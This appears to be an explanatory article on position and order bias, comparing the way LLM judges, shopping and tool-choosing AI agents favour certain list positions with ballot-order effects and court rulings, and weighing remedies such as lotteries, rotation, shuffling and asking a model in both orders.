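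A model that shows little order bias on exam questions can still be biased as a judge. GPT-5.2 was almost unbiased on Li and colleagues' English exam questions, but as a judge it picked the same slot in both orders for 46.0% of the creative writing pairs and 55.6% of the medical reviews.

There seem to be no published figures on position bias in the leading model families of late 2026 (GPT-6, Claude Fable and Gemini 4) when they act as judges. The newest judges with detailed results are Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which changed about 26% and 44% of their verdicts on advertisement placement when the order was swapped. Results for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro give some reason to expect that stronger judges will rarely change a verdict when one answer is clearly better. But both models changed about three in ten verdicts when the answers were almost the same, so a developer comparing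 two similar versions of a product would need to test the judge on equally similar pairs.

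## AI agents that buy products and choose tools

AI agents often choose an option because of its place on a page or in a list, but the favoured place differs between models, and sometimes between tasks for the same model. In one mock shop, a seller gained about as much from moving to the top row as from being able to double the price. In another, most models tended to choose the second of two matched products they looked at. Order matters least when one option is clearly better on something the agent checks. Whoever arranges the options can still gain a lot, because a popular model has the same bias in every purchase.

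### A shop with a random layout

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop called ACES to measure what shopping agents respond to. The agent searches for a product, takes a screenshot of the results page, which shows eight products in two rows of four, and puts one item in the cart. The researchers instruct the agent to choose a good product for a typical person and otherwise use its own judgement. The agent cannot open product pages, so all the information it can use is on the results page.

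The researchers took eight real Amazon listings in each of eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, and made 500 versions of the page for each category. In every version they shuffled the listings, randomly changed their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and randomly assigned labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick". Unlike a ballot lottery, which can randomise only the order of the options, this method also randomised their merits.

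They then fitted a conditional logit, a fuller version of the regression that separates position from appeal. Each product $j$ gets a score

$$U_j = \beta_{\text{row}} + \beta_{\text{column}} + \beta_{\text{price}}\ln(\text{price}_j) + \beta_{\text{rating}}\,\text{rating}_j + \beta_{\text{reviews}}\ln(\text{reviews}_j) + \beta_{\text{label}} + \theta_j$$

where $\theta_j$ covers everything fixed about the product, such as its brand and picture. As in the simpler version, each product has a weight of $e^{U_j}$, and the agent picks it with a probability equal to its share of the eight weights.

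The bottom right corner is the baseline, so its row and column terms are zero. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, the top row adds 1.224 to the score. The first column subtracts 0.297, while the second and third add 0.557 and 0.416.

Suppose all eight products are identical, so that only position separates them. The product at bottom right scores 0 and has a weight of $e^0 = 1$. The product in the second column of the top row scores 1.224 + 0.557 = 1.781, which gives it a weight of 5.94. The eight weights add up to 22.02, so the model picks these two products with probabilities of

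$$\frac{1}{22.02} \approx 4.5\% \qquad\qquad \frac{5.94}{22.02} \approx 27\%$$

The same calculation for all eight positions and three models gives the table below. If position made no difference, every figure would be 12.5%.

| Model and row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, top | 11.5% | 27.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, bottom | 3.4% | 7.9% | 6.9% | 4.5% |
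| GPT-4.1, top | 37.4% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4.1, bottom | 13.1% | 4.4% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, top | 13.1% | 8.1% | 20.1% | 17.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, bottom | 9.3% | 5.8% | 14.3% | 12.1% |

All three models favour the top row, but their column preferences differ. The top left corner would triple a product's share with GPT-4.1 but is slightly worse than an average position with Claude, so no single position on the page acts as first place for all three models. The figures for individual corners are less certain than those for whole rows and columns, because the regression assumes that the top row helps equally in every column.

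### What the top row is worth

The regression also converts position into money. Claude Sonnet 4's price coefficient is −1.623, so multiplying a product's price by $\lambda$ lowers its score by $1.623 \ln\lambda$. Moving the product to the top row raises its score by 1.224. The two changes cancel out when

$$\lambda = e^{1.224/1.623} \approx 2.13$$

A seller who moved up a row could therefore slightly more than double the price and sell as much as before. This estimate is rough because the random price changes doubled only about one price in a hundred. The same move would offset a 91% price increase with GPT-4.1 but only a 17% increase with Gemini 2.5 Flash. For comparison, an extra 0.1 in the average rating would offset a 35% price increase with Claude.

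It also seems to contradict the two-product tests, where first place was worth only 1–3% of the price to models that respond to price. Another ACES experiment may explain the difference. Allouah and colleagues showed the agents listings that were identical except that one cost 1% less. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the cheaper one 99.5% of the time, and GPT-4.1 about 91% of the time. An agent can easily tell which product is the better buy when only the price differs. But when brand, features and reviews also differ, as they do on most real results pages, it has no obvious way to decide how much a lower price should count, so position can affect its choice more.

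### Plain lists, instructions and updates

To check whether the bias came from the way the models read screenshots, Allouah and colleagues gave them the same products as a plain ranked list of data, as a shop might supply them directly to an agent. Position still affected the models' choices. With identical products, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the first item about 30% of the time and the last about 4%. GPT-4.1 also favoured the first item. Gemini favoured the third, although the researchers ran only a fifth as many trials with it.

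Telling the agents "Do not be influenced by the position of the product" didn't remove the bias either. Claude's coefficient for the top row fell from 1.250 to 1.039. The researchers call this change statistically insignificant, but it is more than three times its standard error, so the instruction probably helped a little. Claude was still 2.8 times as likely to pick a product in the top row as an identical one directly below it. Adding that the user was price sensitive made a much bigger difference, because Claude then gave price so much weight that a place in the top row was worth only about 11% of the price.

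A model update can change the bias without any change to the shop. Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview had a very slight preference for the bottom row, with a coefficient of −0.07. After Google replaced it with the official Gemini 2.5 Flash, the coefficient was 0.59, a preference for the top row. One Fitbit watch's market share fell by 25 percentage points after the switch. The official version's preference for the top row also grew between August and September 2025, while Claude and GPT-4.1 barely changed.

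Newer models have superseded all the models tested in these experiments, and the researchers deliberately left out models that reason in writing before they answer. The exact coefficients are therefore a poor guide to how agents choose in late 2026.

### Looking at one page after another

Many agents open product pages in turn instead of choosing from a single screen. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested 17 models this way with software called ABxLab. The agent had two product pages open in separate browser tabs, could take up to ten actions, and had to add one of the products to its cart. The researchers used three sets of 50 pairs. The first set contained ordinary pairs with similar prices and ratings, the second had pairs with equal ratings, and in the third the researchers also made the prices equal.

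The table shows how many percentage points more often an agent chose a product when it viewed that product first rather than second. A negative number means the agent chose the product more often when it viewed it second.

| Chooser | Ordinary pairs | Equal ratings | Equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 92.0 | 92.7 |
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | −2.1 | −5.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.7 | −6.2 | −13.6 |
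| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | −38.3 | −23.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | −10.5 | −47.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −13.6 | −22.1 | −50.5 |
| People | 4.0 | – | – |

When ratings and prices were equal, 13 of the 17 models showed a significant order effect, and 12 of those favoured the product they viewed second. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the same product about 25% of the time when it came first and 75% when it came second. Order had more influence as other differences between the products disappeared, most clearly for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

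GPT-4.1 Nano may have been satisficing, since it nearly always bought the first product, and neither a better rating nor a lower price made a detectable difference. But satisficing can't explain a preference for the second product. One possible explanation, which the experiment didn't test, is that the agent is already on the second product's page when it decides, so it can buy that product without switching tabs.

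GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 both favoured the first item in the ACES list but the second product here. A test of how an agent reads a results page therefore doesn't predict what it will do after opening the products.

Cherep and colleagues also asked 30 people to choose between the ordinary pairs. Viewing a product first raised its share by four percentage points, which could easily be chance. The researchers conclude that agents are far more susceptible than people to all the influences they tested, including order, but their evidence on order is weaker than this suggests. Only four of the 17 models showed a significant order effect on the pairs that people saw, and another four had estimates closer to zero than the estimate for people. The widespread effects appeared in the matched pairs, which people never saw. People might also rely more on order when products are very similar, as voters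 do when a ballot gives them little information.

### Accepting the first offer

In some markets the options arrive one at a time. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market where AI agents represent both customers and businesses. A customer's agent searches for businesses, such as Mexican restaurants or building contractors, and exchanges messages with their agents. Those agents send back order proposals, and the customer's agent pays for one.

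Every model had a severe bias towards the first proposal it received. Bansal and colleagues estimate that this bias made responding quickly 10 to 30 times as advantageous as offering better quality. A restaurant in such a market would gain more by answering sooner than by improving its food or lowering its prices.

Among the AI choices studied so far, accepting the first proposal comes closest to satisficing, because the agent may never receive the others. In ABxLab, both products were available from the start, and most models chose the second more often. This difference in availability may explain much of the contrast, although the experiments also differ in many other ways.

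Accepting an early offer can make sense for a customer who is hungry or whose roof is leaking. It makes less sense when an agent can easily collect several quotes and the customer hasn't asked it to hurry.

### Choosing a tool

Agents also choose software tools, such as a weather service or a program that sends email. They often find them in a registry, a public directory where providers describe their own tools. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) gave models a user's request and listings for two tools, and made them call one.

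When the listings were identical, two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini, each picked the first one about 86% of the time, 72 percentage points more often than the second. In an earlier, exploratory experiment with two neutral listings, o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3 also favoured the first slot, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it only 21% of the time. In Buecheler and colleagues' shopping test, the same Claude model nearly always chose the first of two identical pairs of headphones, so its preferred position also depends on the task.

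Order had no effect on nano when one of the tools didn't cover the country or language in the request, but it had a large effect when the tools differed in a numerical limit. In one task, the agent had to email 120 people, and one tool could reach only three recipients while the other could reach 500. The weaker tool's description also praised it with words such as "world-class".

Across four tasks of this kind, nano picked the tool that could do the job only 49% of the time, and it favoured the second slot by 71 points. These figures imply that it chose the working tool about 85% of the time when that tool came second and about 14% when it came first, so the order often decided whether the agent could complete the task. Between identical listings, nano favoured the first slot instead, so a registry couldn't correct the bias by always handicapping the first tool.

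Wang found that nano made fewer mistakes when the registry listed limits in separate fields and left out the sales text. With this format, it picked the working tool 88% of the time, and its preference for the second slot fell to 20 points. GPT-5.4 mini, the more capable of the two, started with a preference of only 14 points, which disappeared with the change.

Wording can matter more than position. When a tool's description combined four kinds of praise, nano picked that tool 98% of the time even when it was listed second. In an exploratory test with five tools, three models always chose the one with the sales-heavy description, wherever it appeared. A provider that can't get the best position may therefore gain as much by rewriting its description.

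### Choosing a supplier in code

A coding agent often has to choose which company's service a program will use, for example to store files or translate text. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) studied whether models prefer services linked to their own developers in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* As part of this, they changed the order of the companies in the prompt for four models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Amazon's Nova Pro. Each agent had to write a program with ten files.

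The agents used the service linked to their own developer 67.3% of the time when it came first in the list, 32.7% when it was in the middle and 30.2% when it came last. In a second agent program, the figures were 53.1% for first place and 26.5% for last. The prompt described the order as arbitrary and not a ranking, so the agents had no good reason to treat it as a recommendation.

When the same four models wrote a single piece of code without working as agents, the average effect disappeared. They chose the linked service 28.9% of the time when it came first and 32.2% when it came last. But this average combines opposite biases. Compared with last place, first place raised the linked service's share by 20 points for IBM's Granite model and lowered it by 18 points for GPT-5.4 mini and 23 for Nova Pro. It is unclear why agentic work produced such a strong overall preference for first place.

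The first supplier used in a program can also affect later choices. Catal and colleagues gave three of the models a first file that already used a particular company's service. About 60% of the later files used the same company, although they did unrelated tasks and could have used any supplier. A company chosen for the first file because of its place in a list may therefore be used in much of the rest of the program, though the researchers didn't test that whole sequence. Moving a finished program to another supplier is often expensive, so even a small initial advantage could last.

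### A list of 48 songs

Models don't always have a stronger order bias than people. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* used 13 models to play large groups of music listeners, each with an age, a country and favourite genres. In the version without information about other listeners' choices, each model simulated 1,440 listeners. Each listener saw the titles of 48 new songs in a random order and picked four to look at more closely.

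Most models spread their picks almost evenly over the 48 positions. Only Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini showed a modest preference for titles early in the list. The people in Music Lab, the 2006 experiment the researchers based their design on, favoured early positions far more strongly.

The comparison is only approximate. The people listened to recordings of different songs and chose how many to try, while the models saw only titles at this stage and had to pick exactly four. The favourite genres may also have given the models a reason to prefer certain titles, so these choices were probably not as close to ties as a choice between identical tools.

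Even so, the difference makes sense, since a person who gets tired or finds enough good songs may never read the 30th title. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, a long list made a model favour the start, but the difference suggests that this needn't always happen.

### Who controls the order

A party that writes the ballot rules can put its own candidates first, as some state laws do for the governor's party. Online shops, tool registries and AI companies have similar power over the lists that agents read. A shop could favour its own brands or sell the best positions to advertisers. These experiments all used simulated settings, so they show what a company could gain by ordering a list to its own advantage, but not whether any company has done so.

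The ACES results suggest that paid placement can work even on an agent that penalises ads. A "Sponsored" label lowered a product's score by 0.135 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.248 with GPT-4.1, while the top row added more than one point with both. A seller who bought a labelled place in the top row would therefore gain much more from the position than it lost from the label. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the label would cancel most of the benefit. In the plain list, GPT-4.1 penalised the label so heavily that a sponsored product in first place did worse than an unlabelled one in last place. A shop that moved its own products up without a label would keep the full advantage.

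If most of a shop's customers use the same model to buy products, that model's bias affects most sales. Using several models would only partly reduce the bias. According to the ACES estimates, if GPT-4.1 made every purchase, the top left corner would get 37% of sales between identical products. An even mix of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 would reduce this to about 24%, but the top row would still get about three-quarters of sales because both models favour it.

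A shop also has more freedom than a government that prints ballots, because it can change the order for each visitor. If it recognises which model is visiting, it could arrange the page to suit that model's bias, then rearrange it after the model is updated.

The order of a list can concentrate sales even when nobody chooses it for their own benefit. In another part of the song experiment, each listener saw how often earlier listeners had recommended each song. For Gemma 3 4B, the correlation between the first 30 listeners' recommendations and later ones was 0.79 when the titles were in random order and 0.998 when the most recommended songs came first. With the sorted list, later listeners therefore reproduced the early ranking almost perfectly. Position may not be the only cause, because the prompt also told the model that the list was in order of popularity. The more capable Claude Sonnet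 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash followed the early choices slightly less closely when the list was sorted.

Allouah and colleagues suggest a public dashboard showing each model's position bias and its sensitivity to prices, ratings and labels. Customers could use it to choose an agent, and regulators could use it to check whether a shop's layout exploits a known bias. Sellers could also use it to decide which position to pay for.

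## Randomising and rotating the order

A lottery gives every candidate the same chance of getting the best place on the ballot, and rotation shares that place among the candidates within a single election. Neither method makes a voter or a language model less biased. An AI service can also show the same model the options in both orders and act only if the two answers agree. Some American states still list the party that did best in the last election first, and recent federal rulings have left those laws in force.

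### Why share the top place?

Order has been found to change some choices. The argument for chance order is that a high place on the list is no sign of merit, and no candidate has a better claim than the others to the votes that come with it. People with equal claims to something should share it if they can and draw lots if they can't, so candidates should share the top place by rotation or, if that isn't possible, have it assigned by lottery.

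Each step can fail. Order may hardly matter when candidates are famous and have party labels, and a high place on a list sorted by quality is a sign of merit. Court disputes are mostly about whether anyone has a claim to the top line. A legislature could argue that incumbents have earned it by their experience, or the largest party by having the most supporters.

Tobriner (1975), writing for a unanimous California Supreme Court in *Gould v. Grubb*, rejected that view. Santa Monica's ballots listed sitting council members first, and a brief supporting the city argued that someone had to benefit from being listed first, so the city could reasonably choose incumbents. Tobriner replied that rotation can remove most of the distortion, and that a government may not deliberately favour incumbents in a way that distorts voters' preferences. If the city wanted voters to know who held the seat, it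 could let candidates print their current job beside their name. When the city also argued that it wasn't responsible for careless voting, Tobriner answered that it had chosen the arrangement that gave the careless votes to incumbents.

### What a lottery and a rotation achieve

Suppose that 49.5% of voters would choose Cohen and 50.5% would choose Garcia if order had no effect, and that being listed first adds 1.3 percentage points, as it did in California's two-candidate local races. If one random draw sets the order for the whole election, both candidates have the same chance of being listed first, but the winner depends on the draw. Cohen wins with 50.8% if listed first and loses with 48.2% if listed second. If each name comes first on half the ballots, the two gains cancel out and Garcia wins with 50.5%.

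When ballot order is drawn by lottery, its effects even out over many elections. But most candidates run only a few times, so someone who loses a school board seat because of the draw may never benefit from a later one.

Rotation cancels the advantage only if every candidate gains equally from first place. If Cohen gained four points and Garcia two, Cohen would still end up one point higher under an equal rotation than if order had no effect. Such differences are plausible, since non-white candidates in California's local races gained more from being listed first than white candidates did.

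Neither method changes how anyone votes. Chance order only spreads the careless votes, including donkey votes, among the candidates.

### Cost, confusion and small effects

Florida's election officials raised practical objections to rotation when Democratic voters and organisations sued over the state's rule, which lists the last elected governor's party first for every office. In *Jacobson v. Florida Secretary of State*, Pryor (2020) summarises their testimony that a fixed party order prevents confusion, helps voters find their candidates quickly and limits layout errors across 67 counties and more than 6,000 precincts. A representative of a voting machine company didn't know whether its machines could rotate the two parties, and thought the changes could take up to a year.

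These costs come from rotation, since a lottery needs only one draw and one version of each ballot. But rotation is less unusual than the Florida testimony suggests. Tobriner cited a count of 18 states that used it in 1972 and called it generally feasible.

Voters benefit from a predictable list. Someone who always votes for the same party can find its candidates faster when they appear in the same place for every office, and an inconsistent order can cause mistakes, as it did in North Carolina's judicial races. But a state can keep the party order consistent within each ballot and still share the top line between parties by reversing that order on half of the ballots. On ballots without parties, alphabetical order makes a name easier to find, as Tobriner acknowledged, but voters can also use a sample ballot to find their candidates before election day.

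The effect may be too small to justify randomising or rotating the order. The trial judge in Florida accepted Jon Krosnick's estimate, based on past elections, of about five percentage points for major-party candidates. Another expert disputed it, with some reason. It is well above what the studies in California and New Hampshire found for major parties in general elections. Florida also uses the same party order throughout the state, so Krosnick had no lottery or rotation to separate the effect of order from changes in the parties' popularity.

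This objection is much weaker for primaries. Ho and Imai calculated that ballot order might have changed the winner in as many as 12% of the California primary races they examined. A state also doesn't need to know the size of the effect before holding a draw, because a draw costs so little that it is worthwhile even if the effect is tiny.

Pryor also pointed out that no rotation can be exactly equal, because officials don't know in advance how many people will vote in each precinct or where the voters who pick the first name live. The resulting inequality matters little. Suppose first place is worth two points and Cohen, one of five candidates, comes first for 22% of voters instead of 20%. Cohen gains 0.04 points more than under an equal rotation. If Cohen came first on every ballot, the excess would be 1.6 points.

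Pryor also asked what an equal share would be. A state could divide the top line between the two main parties, among all parties, or in proportion to each party's registered voters. Minnesota gives it to the major party that won the fewest votes at the last election. The argument for chance order supports giving every candidate an equal turn, including those from minor parties, because its premise is that no candidate has a special claim to the top line. Proportional shares conflict with that premise because they treat support as a reason for a better place. A court may still be right that nothing in the Constitution requires equal turns.

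### California, Tasmania and New Jersey

Until 1975, incumbents came first in most of California's statewide elections. Santa Monica also listed them first, and two challengers in its 1973 city council election sued over the rule in *Gould v. Grubb*. After a four-day trial, the judge found that each of the first four places gave an advantage in this race for four seats. (Later evidence from California races for two or three seats suggests that first place gets most of the advantage.) The city had no time to print rotated ballots, so the judge ordered it to draw lots.

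The state's Supreme Court upheld that order. Tobriner reasoned that extra votes for incumbents dilute the votes of everyone who supports a challenger, so the city needed a compelling reason for its rule and had none. The court also rejected alphabetical order, because it always disadvantages candidates whose surnames come late in the alphabet. Tobriner called rotation the most equitable system, but accepted lotteries because they don't consistently put the same group at a disadvantage. The legislature responded by adopting the alphabet draw that California still uses.

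In 1958, Arizona's Supreme Court struck down alphabetical order on voting machines. The state already rotated names on its paper ballots at the time. In 1972, the highest court in Massachusetts declined to decide whether listing incumbents first was lawful, and the state still lists them first in elections for regional school committees.

In Tasmania, voters rank candidates, and parties used to choose the order of names within their own group on the ballot paper. Since a by-election in 1980, the state has gone further than a lottery by printing its ballot papers in equal batches, each with the names in a different order. Australians call this Robson rotation, after Neil Robson, the state MP who proposed it. The Australian Capital Territory adopted it in 1995.

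Equal batches largely resolve Pryor's worry about uneven precincts if each polling place receives a mixture of them. On a ranked ballot, if officials only moved the top name to the bottom each time, most donkey votes for Cohen would list Garcia second. A wider range of orders would spread these second preferences among more candidates.

New Jersey's dispute was about the layout of the whole ballot. Counties could give some primary candidates a better position than others, often by placing the local party's favourites together in one prominent column. A federal judge blocked the practice in 2024, and the legislature then changed the format. According to *Last Remaining New Jersey County Agrees to Settle 2024 Lawsuit* (Winger, 2026), the case ended on 4 August 2026, when Bergen County became the last county sued to agree never to use the old format again.

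Winger thinks the settlement establishes that the old format was unconstitutional, but a settlement is weaker than a final ruling because it sets no precedent for other ballots. Most of the state's general election ballots still put all minor-party and independent candidates together in a third column, and Winger blames this layout for the unusually few votes they get. Shuffling the names within that column wouldn't help them, since voters may overlook the whole column.

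### What US federal courts have decided

Federal courts have disagreed about ballot order rules that favour incumbents or successful parties. The table lists the main rulings, including older ones cited in *Mecinas v. Hobbs* (Rakoff, 2022) and by the Fourth Circuit (2021), the federal appeals court that covers West Virginia.

| Court and year | Who came first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court, 1970 | Incumbents, when officials broke ties for first place | Unlawful (the court upheld an earlier ruling without a full opinion) |
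| Seventh Circuit, 1977 | The party in office | Unlawful |
| Seventh Circuit, 1979 | The two major parties, above all others | Lawful without proof of deliberate discrimination |
| Eighth Circuit, 1980 | Incumbents | Unlawful |
| Eleventh Circuit, 2020 | The last elected governor's party (Florida) | Not a question for federal courts |
| Fourth Circuit, 2021 | The party that won the state's last presidential vote (West Virginia) | Lawful |
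| Ninth Circuit, 2022 | The party that led the county's last vote for governor (Arizona) | The challenge could go ahead |

In the Florida case, Pryor held that the plaintiffs had shown no injury of their own and had sued the wrong official, because county supervisors put the names on the ballot. He also compared the case to disputes over electoral districts drawn to favour a party. The Supreme Court had barred federal judges from deciding those disputes in 2019 because it could find no legal standard of fairness. Ballot Access News' *Eleventh Circuit Won’t Rehear Florida Democratic Party Lawsuit on Ballot Order* reported that the court refused to reconsider the Florida case, and said its opinion conflicted with 50 years of rulings by other federal courts.

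Rakoff saw no such difficulty with ballot order, because any order that ignores party would resolve the complaint. A judge who redraws districts, by contrast, has to decide how much power each party should have.

The Fourth Circuit agreed that courts could hear these cases but upheld West Virginia's rule. Although it accepted that being listed first wins votes, it called the burden on the other party "modest" and justified by a consistent party order. It considered the rule neutral because either party could win the state's next presidential vote and be listed first. Judge Wynn dissented, calling the rule an unconstitutional head start for the dominant party. The trial court dismissed the case in October 2021 (McGinnis, 2025, *Nelson v. Warner*).

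The neutrality argument is weak if the aim is equal chances. A lottery gives each party the same chance of first place, while West Virginia's rule gives the extra votes from being listed first to the party that is already ahead. That party is also listed first in the race that decides the next order, so the rule could in principle help it stay first. The court noted that nobody had shown that ballot order changed a presidential result in West Virginia in the past 30 years. This feedback is more plausible in Florida, which has had closer races.

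Florida's history also shows how taking turns in this way differs from rotation. Between 1951 and 2020, its rule put Democrats first in 20 general elections and Republicans first in 14, including the last ten. A Democrat who lost narrowly in 2018 gained nothing from the party's turns decades earlier.

No court made a final decision on whether Arizona's rule is constitutional. Democracy Docket's *Arizona Ballot Order* reports that the two sides agreed to drop the case, and that the Supreme Court then refused the state's request to reverse the Ninth Circuit's ruling. Arizona and Florida both kept their rules for the 2026 elections (Soule, 2026, *Why are Republicans listed first on Florida's ballots?*; Fischer, *Party performance decides ballot order in Arizona elections*). Delaware's rule always lists Democrats first and Republicans second.

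### Shuffling the options for an AI model

A shopping service can shuffle its products before every query, which is like giving each voter a ballot with the names in random order. Two identical pairs of headphones will then each get about half the recommendations, whichever position the model favours. This is fair to the sellers, and it prevents anyone from buying or engineering a permanent place at the top.

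Randomising the order does much less for the customer, who gets one answer based on one order. When one of two identical products cost 10% more, GPT-4o mini chose the more expensive one 35% of the time, averaged over both orders. Shuffling would produce the same average, so it can't lower that figure. One customer's better answer also doesn't compensate another who overpaid, whereas in an election the biased votes for one candidate can offset those for another.

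### Asking in both orders

Suppose a judge model picks the better of two answers 90% of the time when it comes first and 60% of the time when it comes second. One call in a random order is right 75% of the time. If the developer instead makes one call in each order, and chance affects the two calls independently, the results are:

| Result | Calculation | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Both calls pick the better answer | 0.9 × 0.6 | 54% |
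| Both calls pick the worse answer | 0.1 × 0.4 | 4% |
| The calls disagree | 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 | 42% |

If the developer accepts a verdict only when the calls agree, the judge decides 58% of the pairs and is right about 93% of the time on those. The other 42% still need a decision. Tossing a coin for them brings the overall accuracy back to 75%, exactly what a single call achieved at half the cost. This is true for any accuracies $p$ and $q$ in the two orders:

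$$pq + \frac{p(1-q) + q(1-p)}{2} = \frac{p+q}{2}$$

The second call therefore helps only if the developer does something better than guess when the answers disagree. The next table compares some ways to handle disagreements for the same judge.

| Method | Average calls per pair | Right overall |
|---|---|---|
| One call in random order | 1 | 75% |
| Both orders, then a coin toss | 2 | 75% |
| Both orders, then a third call in random order | 2.42 | 85.5% |
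| Both orders, repeated until they agree | 3.45 | 93% |
| Both orders, then a person who is always right | 2 | 96% |

The two methods that rely on more calls work this well only if each repeated call is independent of the earlier ones. Suppose instead that the judge is right in both orders on 60% of pairs, wrong in both on 10%, and always picks whichever answer comes first on the remaining 30%. It is still right 90% of the time when the better answer comes first and 60% when it comes second. But when its verdicts in the two orders agree, they are right only 86% of the time. A third call leaves overall accuracy at 75%, and the two orders will never agree on 30% of pairs.

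Real models may be closer to this second case. In the repeated political science studies, reversing the order changed the winner far more often than repeating the same comparison did. When a model's errors are this stable, a developer will learn more from a different model, a person or additional information than from asking the same model again.

The right response to a disagreement depends on what the choice is for. A developer compiling a ranking can count it as a tie. In training data, it may be better to drop the pair, though this leaves mostly easy comparisons. A shopping agent can treat the products as tied and buy the cheaper one. An employer should have a person read both applications, since a coin toss would also be arbitrary.

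Agreement also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The two-order rule would have accepted every creative writing verdict that Kimi-K2.6 got wrong in both orders.

An agent has to make these checks before it acts, because it can't undo every purchase or message. It also needs to have all the options before it shuffles them. In the simulated market where agents accepted the first proposal, the other proposals hadn't arrived yet, so the agents would have had to wait for several offers before shuffling could help.

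### Lists of more than two

For five products, rotation takes five calls, while testing every order takes 120. The service can recommend whichever product wins most of the calls. Once one product has won three, the service can stop, since the remaining two calls can't change the result.

Rotation keeps most products next to the same neighbours, so a product may always follow a particularly attractive rival. With four products, the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB avoid this with no more orders than rotation uses. Each product appears once in each position and once directly after every other product. Five products need ten orders for the same balance.

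It takes fewer calls to ask for a shortlist of two and then compare those two in both orders. This needs only three calls, but a good product can still miss the shortlist because of its place in the original list.

### When the order should stay

Shuffling removes useful information when the order reflects merit. Suppose a search engine's top result is the best of five half the time, and the model can't tell the results apart. If the model picks the first result, it will be right half the time with the original order, but only one time in five after a shuffle.

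The service can often shuffle the results and still keep the information about relevance by giving the model each result's relevance score. Similarly, California can print a candidate's job without listing incumbents first. The model may give the score too much weight, but the developer can test for that separately from the effect of position. If the search returns hundreds of results, the service still needs the ranking to choose which ones the model will read, but it can shuffle those before passing them to the model.

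The order of some lists is part of their meaning. The steps in a set of instructions, the messages in a conversation and the points on a scale from "poor" to "excellent" make less sense when shuffled. A developer can reverse a scale to test for order effects, but shuffling it would confuse both people and models.

A ranking by relevance saves time for a person reading the results. The service can therefore shuffle the list the model reads and still show the customer a sorted one.

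### How a shuffle goes wrong

An order that looks random can still be unfair. North Carolina, for instance, draws a single letter, which gives candidates different chances of coming first depending on their surnames. Ho and Imai mention anecdotal evidence that people in other states have manipulated ballot order. The Center for Civic Design warns that someone drawing slips by hand could recognise a name or letter. It prefers a mechanical device with numbered or lettered balls because observers can watch it work. It also advises officials to publish the order only after candidates can no longer enter the race.

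The Center is more sceptical of computers, partly because it thinks a program won't produce the same result twice. But if officials publish the program and the number that starts its random sequence, anyone can reproduce the order and check it. Officials would have to choose that number by a public draw, or someone could try many numbers and keep one that gave the order they wanted.

Rotation can still give candidates unequal turns at the top of the ballot. Besides rotating names, the Center suggests starting a randomly drawn alphabet one letter later in each successive district. If a state did this with the Center's example alphabet in a race between the five school board candidates, the gaps between their initials would determine how often each came first. Over 26 districts, Garcia would come first in 16, Cohen in four, Williams in three, Tawa in two and Li in one. California avoids this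 in statewide races by moving the top name to the bottom, rather than moving the starting letter.

Programmers can make a similar mistake when they shuffle options for a model by taking an ordinary sorting routine and replacing each comparison of two items with a coin toss. Suppose the routine starts with the alphabetical list and inserts one name at a time, moving it up a place for every head and stopping at the first tail. Williams, last on the list, needs four heads in a row to reach the top.

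| | Cohen | Garcia | Li | Tawa | Williams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of coming first with the faulty shuffle | 31% | 31% | 21% | 12% | 6% |
| Chance with a fair shuffle | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A fair shuffle picks the first name at random from all five, the second from the remaining four, and so on. Even a fair shuffle fails if the service runs it once and stores the result, because every customer then gets the same order. A developer can catch both a biased shuffle and a stored order by recording the orders the model receives and counting how often each option comes first. In 1,000 queries, the faulty routine would put Williams first about 63 times instead of the expected 200.

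## Changing the instructions, the scoring or the model

Developers can also leave the list alone and change how the model chooses from it. Telling a model to ignore the order does little. Written reasoning, statistical corrections and extra training can all reduce order bias. Two redesigned kinds of network remove it completely, but only people who can modify the model itself can use them. Some of these remedies spread a model's answers more evenly across positions without reducing how many individual answers depend on the order.

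### Instructions and written reasoning

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. Zheng and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options were in random order and that it should consider them fairly. The variation in its accuracy across answer letters rose slightly on MMLU, from 5.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 also kept most of its preference for the top row of a shop page after a similar instruction.

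Written reasoning can help much more. In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B judge pairs of answers from MT-Bench in both orders. It gave the same verdict both times for 25.2% of pairs without reasoning and 68.2% with it. The share of pairs it judged correctly in both orders rose from 22.2% to 58.0%.

But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, the same model became more consistent but no more accurate. Across all 24 orders, it chose its most common answer to a question 53.9% of the time, up from 40.0%, while its accuracy fell from 27.3% to 24.5%, about what guessing would achieve. Reasoning also made order bias worse for Qwen3-32B as a judge and for several small models choosing between gambles. Reasoning always takes more time and costs more money, because the model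 has to write more.

Guo and Vosoughi (2025), in *Serial Position Effects of Large Language Models*, likewise found that prompts, reasoning and training varied in how well they worked. They suggest offering two options instead of many, keeping prompts short and putting crucial information first. The last tip suits a prompt with one vital fact, but not a list of rival products, because someone still has to choose which product goes first.

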